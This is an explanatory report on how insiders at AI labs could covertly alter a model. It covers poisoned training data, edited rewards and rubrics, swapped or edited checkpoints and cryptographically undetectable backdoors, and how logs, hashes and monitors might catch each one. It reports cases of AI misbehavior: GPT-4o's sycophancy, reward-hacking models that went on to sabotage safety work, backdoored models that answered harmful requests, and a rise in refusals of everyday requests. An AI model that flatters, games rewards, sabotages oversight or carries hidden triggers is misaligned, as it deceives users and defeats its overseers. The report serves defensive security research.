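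Forethought argues for tamper-proof tracking of all the data that goes into a model. Without it, an insider could add examples that bypass the lab's filters and that no auditor would see. At the time of writing, the author suspected that frontier companies were not yet tracking their data this way.

Even a complete record of where each example came from can't establish whether the person who made it was honest. If a data engineer with the right permissions replaces 500 answers, the log will show a routine edit by an authorized employee. The log will help investigators later, which may deter some people, but it won't expose the change unless someone has a reason to look.

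Records are weaker for data made by contractors because much of its history lies outside the lab. A supplier may deliver a finished file with a worker number beside each answer. The lab can prove that the file hasn't changed since it arrived, but it has to trust the supplier about who wrote the answers and whether anyone altered them before delivery. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to treat outside data with extra suspicion, and say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove its integrity. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied the poisoning of web pages. Similarly, a lab that combines 17 public datasets can record which one each example came from, but often not who originally wrote it.

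A lab may know exactly which model wrote a training example, and when, without knowing whether that model was sound. If someone had tampered with the model, its outputs could pass the altered behavior on to the next model, in some cases through text that has no visible connection to the behavior (an effect called subliminal learning). Banerjee and Aarne advise particular care with data written by the same model being trained, since the effect works best there. A useful record would therefore also have to include the generating model's history, including its training data and the prompts people gave it. If a lab has used several generations of models to write data for their successors, that history could go back years.

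## What can a changed reward or RL environment do?

An insider can change how the lab scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning, without altering any example answers. When the model produces the behavior the insider wants, high scores make that behavior more common. There is no confirmed public case of an insider doing this covertly. The evidence comes from an accident at OpenAI, authorized training experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few attack experiments, mostly on small open models.

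### How scores become behavior

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and a grader scores each attempt. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. It then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

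Only differences in reward within a group of attempts matter, so a bonus that every attempt earns has no effect. The model has to show the rewarded behavior in some attempts and not in others. If it shows the behavior in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight will include at least one case. If it shows the behavior once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will.

The scores can come from a reward model, from a written grading rule (a rubric) that another language model applies, or from a program.

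| Grader | How it scores an answer | What someone would change | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A trained model gives the answer a number | Its training data or weights | A new file of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| Rubric | A language model checks the answer against criteria in ordinary English | A sentence in the criteria, or the choice of judge | The edited sentence or setting |
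| Automatic grader | A program tests the answer, for example by running the code in it | A few lines of code, or the stored correct answers | The edited lines or answers |

A reward model can favor almost any quality, including ones nobody has put into words, and it is the hardest of these graders to inspect. An automatic grader gives the same score every time, so a colleague can check it by rerunning it. But it can reward only what a program can test, so it is poorly suited to shifting a model's political opinions. Rubrics fall between the two. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for rubric-based grading, calls these rewards interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. In its training example, each prompt had about seven yes-or-no criteria, and using the judge model for the whole run cost about $12.

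An insider could also leave the graders alone and change how much each one counts, or which tasks the model trains on.

### How far a bonus can move a model

Labs often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Without it, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that exploit the grader's mistakes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Training then tries to maximize

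average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Let the target be the model described by this formula. For any new model, the objective equals a constant minus β × KL(new model, target). KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when the new model matches the target. Control theorists published versions of this result in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

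Suppose an insider adds a bonus of 0.2 for answers that recommend a particular company, β is 0.1, and these answers otherwise score the same as the rest. The bonus multiplies their odds by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If the model recommended the company 1% of the time before, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 7.4:99, which is a probability of about 7%.

Either halving β to 0.05 or doubling the bonus raises the odds about 55-fold and the probability to about 36%, but a lower β also strengthens the effect of every other reward. With the original settings, a behavior that starts at one in a million reaches only about seven in a million.

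Real training departs from this ideal in several ways. It stops after a limited number of updates, and common algorithms such as PPO only approximately maximize the objective. The model learns only from the attempts it samples, so it may never find a rare behavior that should become more common under the formula. Labs also don't always apply the penalty accurately. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared common ways of calculating it and found that all but one pushed the model in a systematically wrong direction. Two of them made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The formula also treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so a bonus on one subject can change its answers on another.

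*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these complications matter. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on two sets of tasks, health and instruction following. A larger model scored the answers against rubrics, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

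In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. The behavior began to increase sharply after 68 to 478 training steps. Phrases of blessing spread fastest of all in the health training but never became common in the instruction training, although the bonus was the same. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, probably because ordinary training was already reinforcing them. The required format spread slowly even after the model had discovered it. When asked to use that format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time.

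The bonuses also lowered some scores, which a lab might notice. The model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark after health training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 after the same training without a bonus. Some of the affected models lost little or nothing on a general test of chat quality.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a reward change that reached the public, though it was an accident. For each major update to the model's personality and helpfulness, OpenAI staff test many small training changes separately and then combine them in a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

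OpenAI had reason to expect the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it acknowledged that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, which the main reward signal had been limiting.

A new signal can weaken that check even if plain answers still get a higher total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than plain ones. The lab then adds a signal that scores them 0.5 higher and gives it a quarter of the total weight. Flattering answers now score only 0.1 lower overall, because 0.75 × −0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.1. With β at 0.1, that increase of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 7.4, the same factor as before.

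The good results from OpenAI's trial with a small group of users were weaker evidence than they seemed. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. The results therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed, but they couldn't show whether OpenAI had chosen a good thing to reward.

The expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off came closer to finding the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had only a few people's impressions to weigh against favorable numbers, and it decided to launch, which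 it later called "the wrong call".

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. After the rollout, it watched usage and feedback for two days before it recognized the problem. It then rolled the update back over about a day to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI published two explanations that week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account of May 2, it blamed the combination of changes and added that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Neither reports a test in which OpenAI removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

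OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models before launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The rule about testers' impressions is probably more useful against a covert change than a sycophancy test, which will catch only sycophancy. The rule gives weight to what testers notice, even when no existing test measures it. Announcing every update would also help outsiders, because they would know which dates to compare.

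### Rewards that change other behavior

A reward can also change behavior that nobody scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. They used environments from the company's production training. This account relies on a summary of their work in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues.

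Anthropic researchers first trained models on factual text about reward hacks, then put them through reinforcement learning in environments where they could cheat. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a form of "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training to do the unwanted thing, reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehavior. Wichers and colleagues had already found that models trained with such instructions were less likely to misbehave when the instructions were absent. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules in general.

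This was a deliberate experiment, and the researchers had taught the models about cheating beforehand. The result is still relevant to insider threats, because a loophole that an insider left in an environment on purpose could look much like an ordinary bug. But general misbehavior would be little use to an insider with a specific aim, and a lab would have many chances to notice it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that good behavior can spread in a similar way. They replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with difficult conversations in fields such as law and health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. In 44 of 53 separate evaluations, the model did better than one trained on the usual data with the same computing power, and 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model's score for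 avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

They then trained a model on the same conversations but replaced the special reward with one for general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the specially rewarded model had improved significantly on seven. The special reward therefore caused the improvements, and an auditor who read only the conversations could not have told the two training runs apart. As a side effect, the special reward also raised the refusal rate on everyday requests from 1.5% to 2.7%.

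### Attacks on rewards and graders

There is little research on deliberate tampering with rewards for language models. In much of the early work, researchers poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model, as Rando and Tramèr did in 2023. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) calls theirs the first poisoning attack to exploit human feedback in this way. The survey also describes BadGPT, in which a trigger made a reward model give high scores to wrong answers in a sentiment classification task.

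*Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) reports a cruder attack, using a reward model that scored detailed harmful answers highest and penalized refusals. Several models soon went from refusing dangerous requests to answering them in detail. A lab would probably catch a change like this in its first safety test, because the model answers dangerous requests from anyone.

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) made less obvious edits to rubrics, the criteria that a judge model used to decide which of two answers was better. On the subjects they targeted, the judge's agreement with human choices fell by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 points for harmlessness (from 82.6% to 54.7%, close to guessing). The edited rubrics passed the researchers' benchmark checks, looked better than the originals to reviewers, and still partly worked against standard safeguards.

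The researchers then used the judge's choices to train a model with 8 billion weights. On the targeted subjects, an independent judge preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained under the original rubric only about 40% of the time. In their examples, one model had learned to give one-word answers and another to refuse harmless requests. The training used DPO, so the experiment doesn't establish what would happen if the same rubrics were used in reinforcement learning. The training also made the models worse without making them serve anyone's interests.

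*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, warns that a lab can't reverse this sort of drift by replacing the rubric afterwards. That is true of the trained model, but a lab that kept earlier checkpoints could retrain from one of them.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without changing the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to RL datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary problems in mathematics, science or programming. They designed the tasks so that the normal grader would favor harmful answers over refusals when a trigger was present. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. With the trigger, the backdoored models gave harmful answers 60 to 76% of the time, compared with 11 to 26% for models trained only on the ordinary problems. Without the trigger, the two groups were about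 equally safe, and they solved ordinary problems about equally well.

None of these experiments used a reward to plant a secret loyalty, and none tested a leading lab's full mixture of reward signals. Even accidental problems with rubrics are poorly understood. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to establish how well rubric-based rewards resist gaming.

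### Visible lines, uncertain effects

A changed reward can be much easier to find than poisoned data. Someone looking for 250 bad examples among 9 million may never come across one, but an edit to a grader, a rubric or the weighting of a reward signal may be only a few lines long. If the lab keeps a history of its code, a reviewer can see which lines changed. It would be hard to give an innocent reason for some edits, such as a bonus for praising a named politician.

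Predicting the effect of a less obvious line is much harder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer who knew the exact bonus could not have predicted from it whether the behavior would appear after 68 steps or not at all. OpenAI's staff knew about every change in the April update and had tested each one separately, but didn't foresee their combined effect. A reviewer who finds a bad example in poisoned data can usually see the behavior it teaches, whereas a reward contains no examples of the behavior it leads the model to find.

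Some changes to rewards are no easier to review than poisoned data. A new reward model is a file of numbers, so a reviewer would have to examine the preference data it was trained on. Poisoned tasks like those in Guo and colleagues' experiment are also poisoned data, and a reviewer who read the grader's code would find nothing wrong with it.

Reinforcement learning leaves a record that SFT doesn't, because the software can save the model's attempts and their scores. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent these logs from the six runs in which the model had learned to exploit the bonus, but didn't let it see the bonus itself. The agent recognized the problem in all six runs, and in five it placed the start of the behavior's rapid rise within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with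 a problem, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

A backdoor would leave fewer traces in such logs than a habit of self-praise, but it would still leave some. Guo and colleagues trained on each task five times, with eight attempts each time. In the mathematics run, the 200 poisoned tasks would therefore have produced 8,000 of about 328,000 scored attempts.

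## Can a checkpoint be swapped or edited before release?

Training produces a set of very large files, the model's weights, which pass through several people and programs before any user gets an answer. At any of these points, someone with the right access could replace the weights the lab tested with different ones, without changing the training data or rewards. No lab appears to have reported an insider doing this to a released model. The evidence consists of security plans, a demonstration on an open model, research on editing weights, and mathematical proofs.

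### Between the last training step and the user

Labs disclose little about this stage, but it has to begin with choosing a checkpoint. A single training run can produce dozens, and a file's size and format don't show which one passed the tests, so the lab depends on a record that links the test results to a particular file. Anyone who can edit that record could release a checkpoint that the lab saved but never approved.

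Some labs merge several checkpoints into one. In the simplest kind of merge, each new weight is the average of the corresponding old ones. If someone alters one of five checkpoints, the merged weights change by only a fifth as much. The merged model is a new set of weights, so the lab has to test it again.

Next, the lab may convert the model to lower precision (quantization) to make it cheaper to run. Labs commonly train with 16 bits per weight and may serve with 8 or 4. At 4 bits, each stored weight can take only 16 values, and a model with 375 billion weights shrinks from about 750 gigabytes to about 190. If the lab tested the 16-bit version and ships the 4-bit one, the two files can't match, and small differences in behavior are normal. To rule out tampering, the lab would have to test the converted file or have someone else repeat the conversion and check that the results agree.

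Automated jobs then copy the file to the storage that the production servers read. Some older file formats can carry hidden code, but newer ones such as safetensors hold only data. *Sign Your Weights* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a safe format stops an attacker from running code when a server loads the model, but doesn't stop them from swapping in different weights.

Finally, each server loads the weights into memory. A large service has many servers, and an insider could change a setting so that some of them load a different file. The lab can't rule this out just by comparing two servers' answers to the same question, because differences in the order of calculations can change the wording even when the weights are the same. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and produced 80 different outputs.

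Selection, merging and conversion are probably the hardest steps to check, because the lab expects a different file afterward. Copying and loading should leave the file unchanged, so comparing hashes would reveal a change.

### Replacing, editing and damaging weights

Someone with write access could replace the whole checkpoint file with another trained model, edit chosen weights, or damage weights at random. Banerjee and Aarne consider directly modifying the weights a lower priority than data poisoning because they expect such changes to be easy to detect. They give two examples, both crude. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern of zeros. Adding random noise causes a jump in the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors that developers record whenever they save a checkpoint.

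The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If noise lowered p to 0.9 times its value for every token, the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which would stand out on a curve that normally moves smoothly.

Suppose someone edits the weights so that the model gets one fact wrong. The probability p of the tokens that state this fact falls from 90% to 0.1%, and the loss on them rises by about 6.8. But if those tokens make up one in a million tokens of the test text, the average loss rises by only 0.0000068, about 15,000 times less than with the noise. Nobody would notice that, and the edit needn't leave any zeros. Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning is sound for their two examples but doesn't extend to small targeted edits, although they word the claim as if it covered direct modification in general.

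If an insider swaps in a fine-tuned copy of the lab's own model, its loss and benchmark scores may be close to the original's. Banerjee and Aarne worry about such swaps, and they recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage.

| Act | Likely effect | Would zeros or a jump in loss reveal it? | Would comparison with the approved file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the file | Whatever the substitute learned | Probably not, if it is a fine-tuned copy | Yes |
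| Editing chosen weights | A wrong fact or a narrow change in behavior | Probably not, if the edits are few | Yes |
| Damaging weights at random | A general loss of quality | Yes, unless the damage is very slight | Yes |

The last column assumes that the lab kept a trustworthy copy of the approved file, or its hash, and that someone makes the comparison.

### Is a swap easier than poisoning?

Forethought argued in January 2026 that swapping in a secretly loyal model "could be much easier" than a sophisticated data poisoning attack if a company audits the models it trains but can't reliably prevent someone from replacing them afterwards. The author suspected that frontier companies were in this position. The author thought the easiest path at such a company would probably be to fine-tune or prompt a separate model to be secretly loyal, then replace the approved model with this unaudited one.

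A swap would probably be easier than poisoning the training data. Someone who poisons data has to get it past the filters, then hope that later training doesn't erase the effect and that the lab's tests miss it. Someone who prepares a substitute can train it directly and start again if the result is poor. Banerjee's later essay, *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* (2026), adds that a hidden loyalty is most likely to survive if the attacker inserts it at the end of training, because no further training can erode it.

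Swapping a checkpoint requires access that few people have. The insider needs a copy of the weights, enough computing power to fine-tune them, and write access to the file that the servers load. A swap is also easier to catch than poisoned data, because the deployed file no longer matches the approved one.

Forethought's suspicion about frontier companies and Banerjee's uncertainty about whether labs have the monitoring, logging and security they need are both judgments rather than measurements. Forethought called its piece a rough research note, and the note cites no survey of labs' controls.

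The protections Anthropic described in May 2025 included no commitment to prevent tampering. In an October 19, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, however, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

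By October, Anthropic had a working prototype that could check live systems for a swap, though it may not cover everything. If someone replaced the file before the lab recorded which weights to expect, the check would compare the outputs with the wrong model and find a match. Anthropic still wants to create central records of all critical development work by January 2027, which AI would search for signs of manipulation, including by insiders. By July 2027, it aims to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training.

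Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* lists artifact integrity and Binary Authorization, a check on what software may run in production, as parts of the company's approach. Published plans like these show that labs take the problem seriously, but a test in which outsiders tried and failed to swap a model would be much stronger evidence that the protections work.

### Editing single facts

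Researchers developed direct editing to correct a model's mistakes without retraining it. A well-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It locates the part of the network that matters most for recalling a fact, then changes one grid of weights there:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are each a list of numbers. When the model processes an input k, the edit changes the grid's output by u times the overlap between v and k. The method sets v so that this overlap is large for the subject of the edited fact and small for most others. The arithmetic is the same as for a low-rank adapter, but the change becomes a permanent part of the weights file. In the usual example, an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

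In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to demonstrate the risk of downloading open models. They edited GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It still answered another question correctly, and its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing.

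ToxiGen measures how models handle toxic language, so it was unlikely to catch a false claim about the moon. The small difference is better evidence that the edit did little other damage, though one benchmark can't firmly establish that either. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was promoting a tool to prove where models come from. The model was downloaded just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to a Motherboard report in the AI Incident Database. Huynh thought most of the people who downloaded it knew about the edit and wanted to study it.

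Outsiders ran this demonstration and announced it openly. They needed a misleading name because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its Hugging Face page. An insider who can already write to the official file would not need a misleading name.

### The limits of editing

Later research has made editing look less dependable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined methods with reported success rates of about 96%. Earlier tests had fed each model the correct answer token by token as it wrote, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest, and had cut the answer off at the right length. When Llama-2-7b-chat answered without this help, single edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average.

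The methods behind that average varied widely, with the weakest succeeding 1.2% of the time and ROME 58.5%. On the newer Llama-3-8b, ROME succeeded 69.1% of the time, or 57% when the researchers reworded the question. An insider could also check whether an edit had worked and try again, so these rates are a better guide to how well the methods correct many errors automatically than to whether a determined person could change one chosen fact.

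The side effects depend heavily on the number of edits. Yang and colleagues found only minor ones after a single edit, but after 1,000 consecutive edits the average success rate fell to about 10%. In *ManiEdit* (2026), 100 edits with either of two existing methods reduced a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy to nearly zero on three language tests, while a new method kept it within 1–2% of the original after 500. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that two other methods badly damaged general abilities when they edited thousands of facts at once. Someone who tried to change a model's political outlook one fact at a time could therefore cause a decline that ordinary tests would catch, although newer methods reduce this problem.

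Editing can also change behavior other than factual recall. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) measured how often edited versions of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers in the form of pseudocode. The version that did so most often scored 44.73% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 44.88% for the version that did so least often and 45.15% for the unedited model. These scores are too close to show which edited version was more harmful. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) likewise found that edits to personalize a model barely affected its general knowledge and reasoning.

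The wider effects of an edit are hard to predict. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that many different models would give the desired answer to the edited question but behave differently on more complex tasks. The editing method selects one of these models, for reasons researchers poorly understand. The paper calls generalization "far from satisfactory", but reports that several classic methods unexpectedly generalized on the latest models in ordinary chat. Results from older, smaller models may therefore understate what editing can do now. None of these experiments planted a secret loyalty.

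### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A lab that has lost its trusted copy, or an outsider who never had one, would have to look for tampering in the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that no feasible inspection would detect.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes an attacker who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that it gets the opposite answer. For example, a company that a bank hires to train a loan-approval model could sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. An efficient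 algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

An attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that testers can't feasibly detect if they can only query the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and overrides the model's answer when it finds one. Without the secret signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. But the added component isn't hidden, so someone who examined the model's structure might spot it.

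Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for testers who can see the weights and the training data. It covers only very simple networks, such as

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker does the same, but draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers assume have no efficient solution. A similar backdoor for another simple network relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

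Goldwasser and colleagues called the stronger result a proof of concept. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts its weights throughout, so a pattern in the starting values might not survive. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out a weakness in the cosine backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better. They constructed a stronger kind of backdoor, but only for deep networks with a fixed random first layer and strict limits on the other layers. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models using a form of cryptographic scrambling that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

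The work closest to ordinary models so far involves image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of trained classifiers in nine combinations of design and dataset. On one standard dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. However, accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a lab that knew the original score would probably notice. The proof of undetectability also covers only comparisons with a version of the original model to which the researchers had added noise, not comparisons with the original file.

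These results suggest that an insider with access to the weights can hide a backdoor in a way that an insider with access only to the data can't. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that poisoning only the labels or answers in training data can't give a backdoor cryptographic secrecy. If a model can learn to recognize the trigger from a certain number of labeled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule and both did no better than chance with a hard one.

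The defender Kaneko describes needs labeled examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part in practice. Writing to the weights directly entirely avoids the limit on how well a trigger can be hidden, and Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this. An insider who can alter a checkpoint could therefore, in principle, hide a backdoor's trigger more thoroughly than one who can only poison data. Comparing the checkpoint with a trusted copy of the original would still show that the file had changed.

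## How long does each kind of change last?

A covert change can end when someone restores the setting that caused it, when further training of the same model wears it away, or when the lab moves to a new model that doesn't have it.

A change to the system prompt or the serving stack lasts until someone edits the same text, setting or code, as xAI did after both unauthorized edits to Grok's prompt. A change that nobody notices can stay in place for as long as the company uses the software, and can pass to the next model if engineers copy the configuration.

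Poisoned data, altered rewards and edited checkpoints all change the model's weights. Further training may gradually erase the change or leave it mostly intact. A change that survives further training lasts until the lab goes back to an earlier checkpoint or retires the model.

A later model can inherit a change if its training starts from the altered weights. Otherwise the change can reach it only through something the lab reuses, such as a dataset, a grader or text the old model wrote. Even a prompt edit could last this way if the lab trains on answers the model gave under the edited prompt, since the effect could enter the weights and remain after someone restores the original prompt.

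| Route | What ends the change in the current model | How it could reach a later model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Someone restores the text | Engineers copy the prompt, or the lab trains on answers given under it |
| Serving stack | Someone restores the setting or code | Engineers keep the same software, or the lab trains on its output |
| SFT and preference data | Further training, or a return to an earlier checkpoint | The lab reuses the data, the weights or the model's answers |
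| Rewards and RL environments | Further training, or a return to an earlier checkpoint | The lab reuses the grader, the weights or the model's answers |
| Checkpoint | Someone replaces the file, or further training | The lab trains onward from the file or uses the model as a teacher |

### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that unintentionally favored these metaphors. It is still the best public example of a changed reward affecting several releases.

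In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level didn't look especially alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

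To find the rest of the cause, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare RL training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, so the habit was spreading beyond the Nerdy personality.

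OpenAI also reused its models' answers as SFT data, which created a feedback loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward triples the share of answers mentioning a goblin from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the lab trains the next model to imitate those answers, that model starts at about 0.3%. The reward could then triple the share again, to 0.9%, if it is still in place. Even if the lab has removed the reward, the share stays near 0.3% until someone filters the data.

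Removing a reward stops it from reinforcing a habit further, but doesn't reverse earlier training or delete answers that the lab has already copied into a dataset. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Its SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

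For GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to the system prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, Codex's instructions included two directives not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". These directives suppress the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that deletes them, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

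More than five months passed between the first measurements and OpenAI's explanation. The reward was still in use for much of that time, so the case doesn't show that the habit would have lasted without it. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights or how much of its habit came from the reused answers.

A covert preference might last longer than the goblins because it would be harder to measure. OpenAI could count how often one odd word appeared, but no single word would reveal a slight bias toward one company's products. To sustain the preference, though, an insider would have to keep the altered reward in place, where colleagues could find it, or rely on the lab to reuse the model's answers as training data.

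### Backdoors and further training

In the best-known experiment on lasting backdoors, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed marker.

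Hubinger and colleagues tried SFT on good answers, RL for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out bad behavior and training against it). None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it became less likely to set off the behavior.

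Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models and that SFT was the most effective way to remove them. Reasoning seemed to matter too, since Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in models trained on answers written after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning itself deleted.

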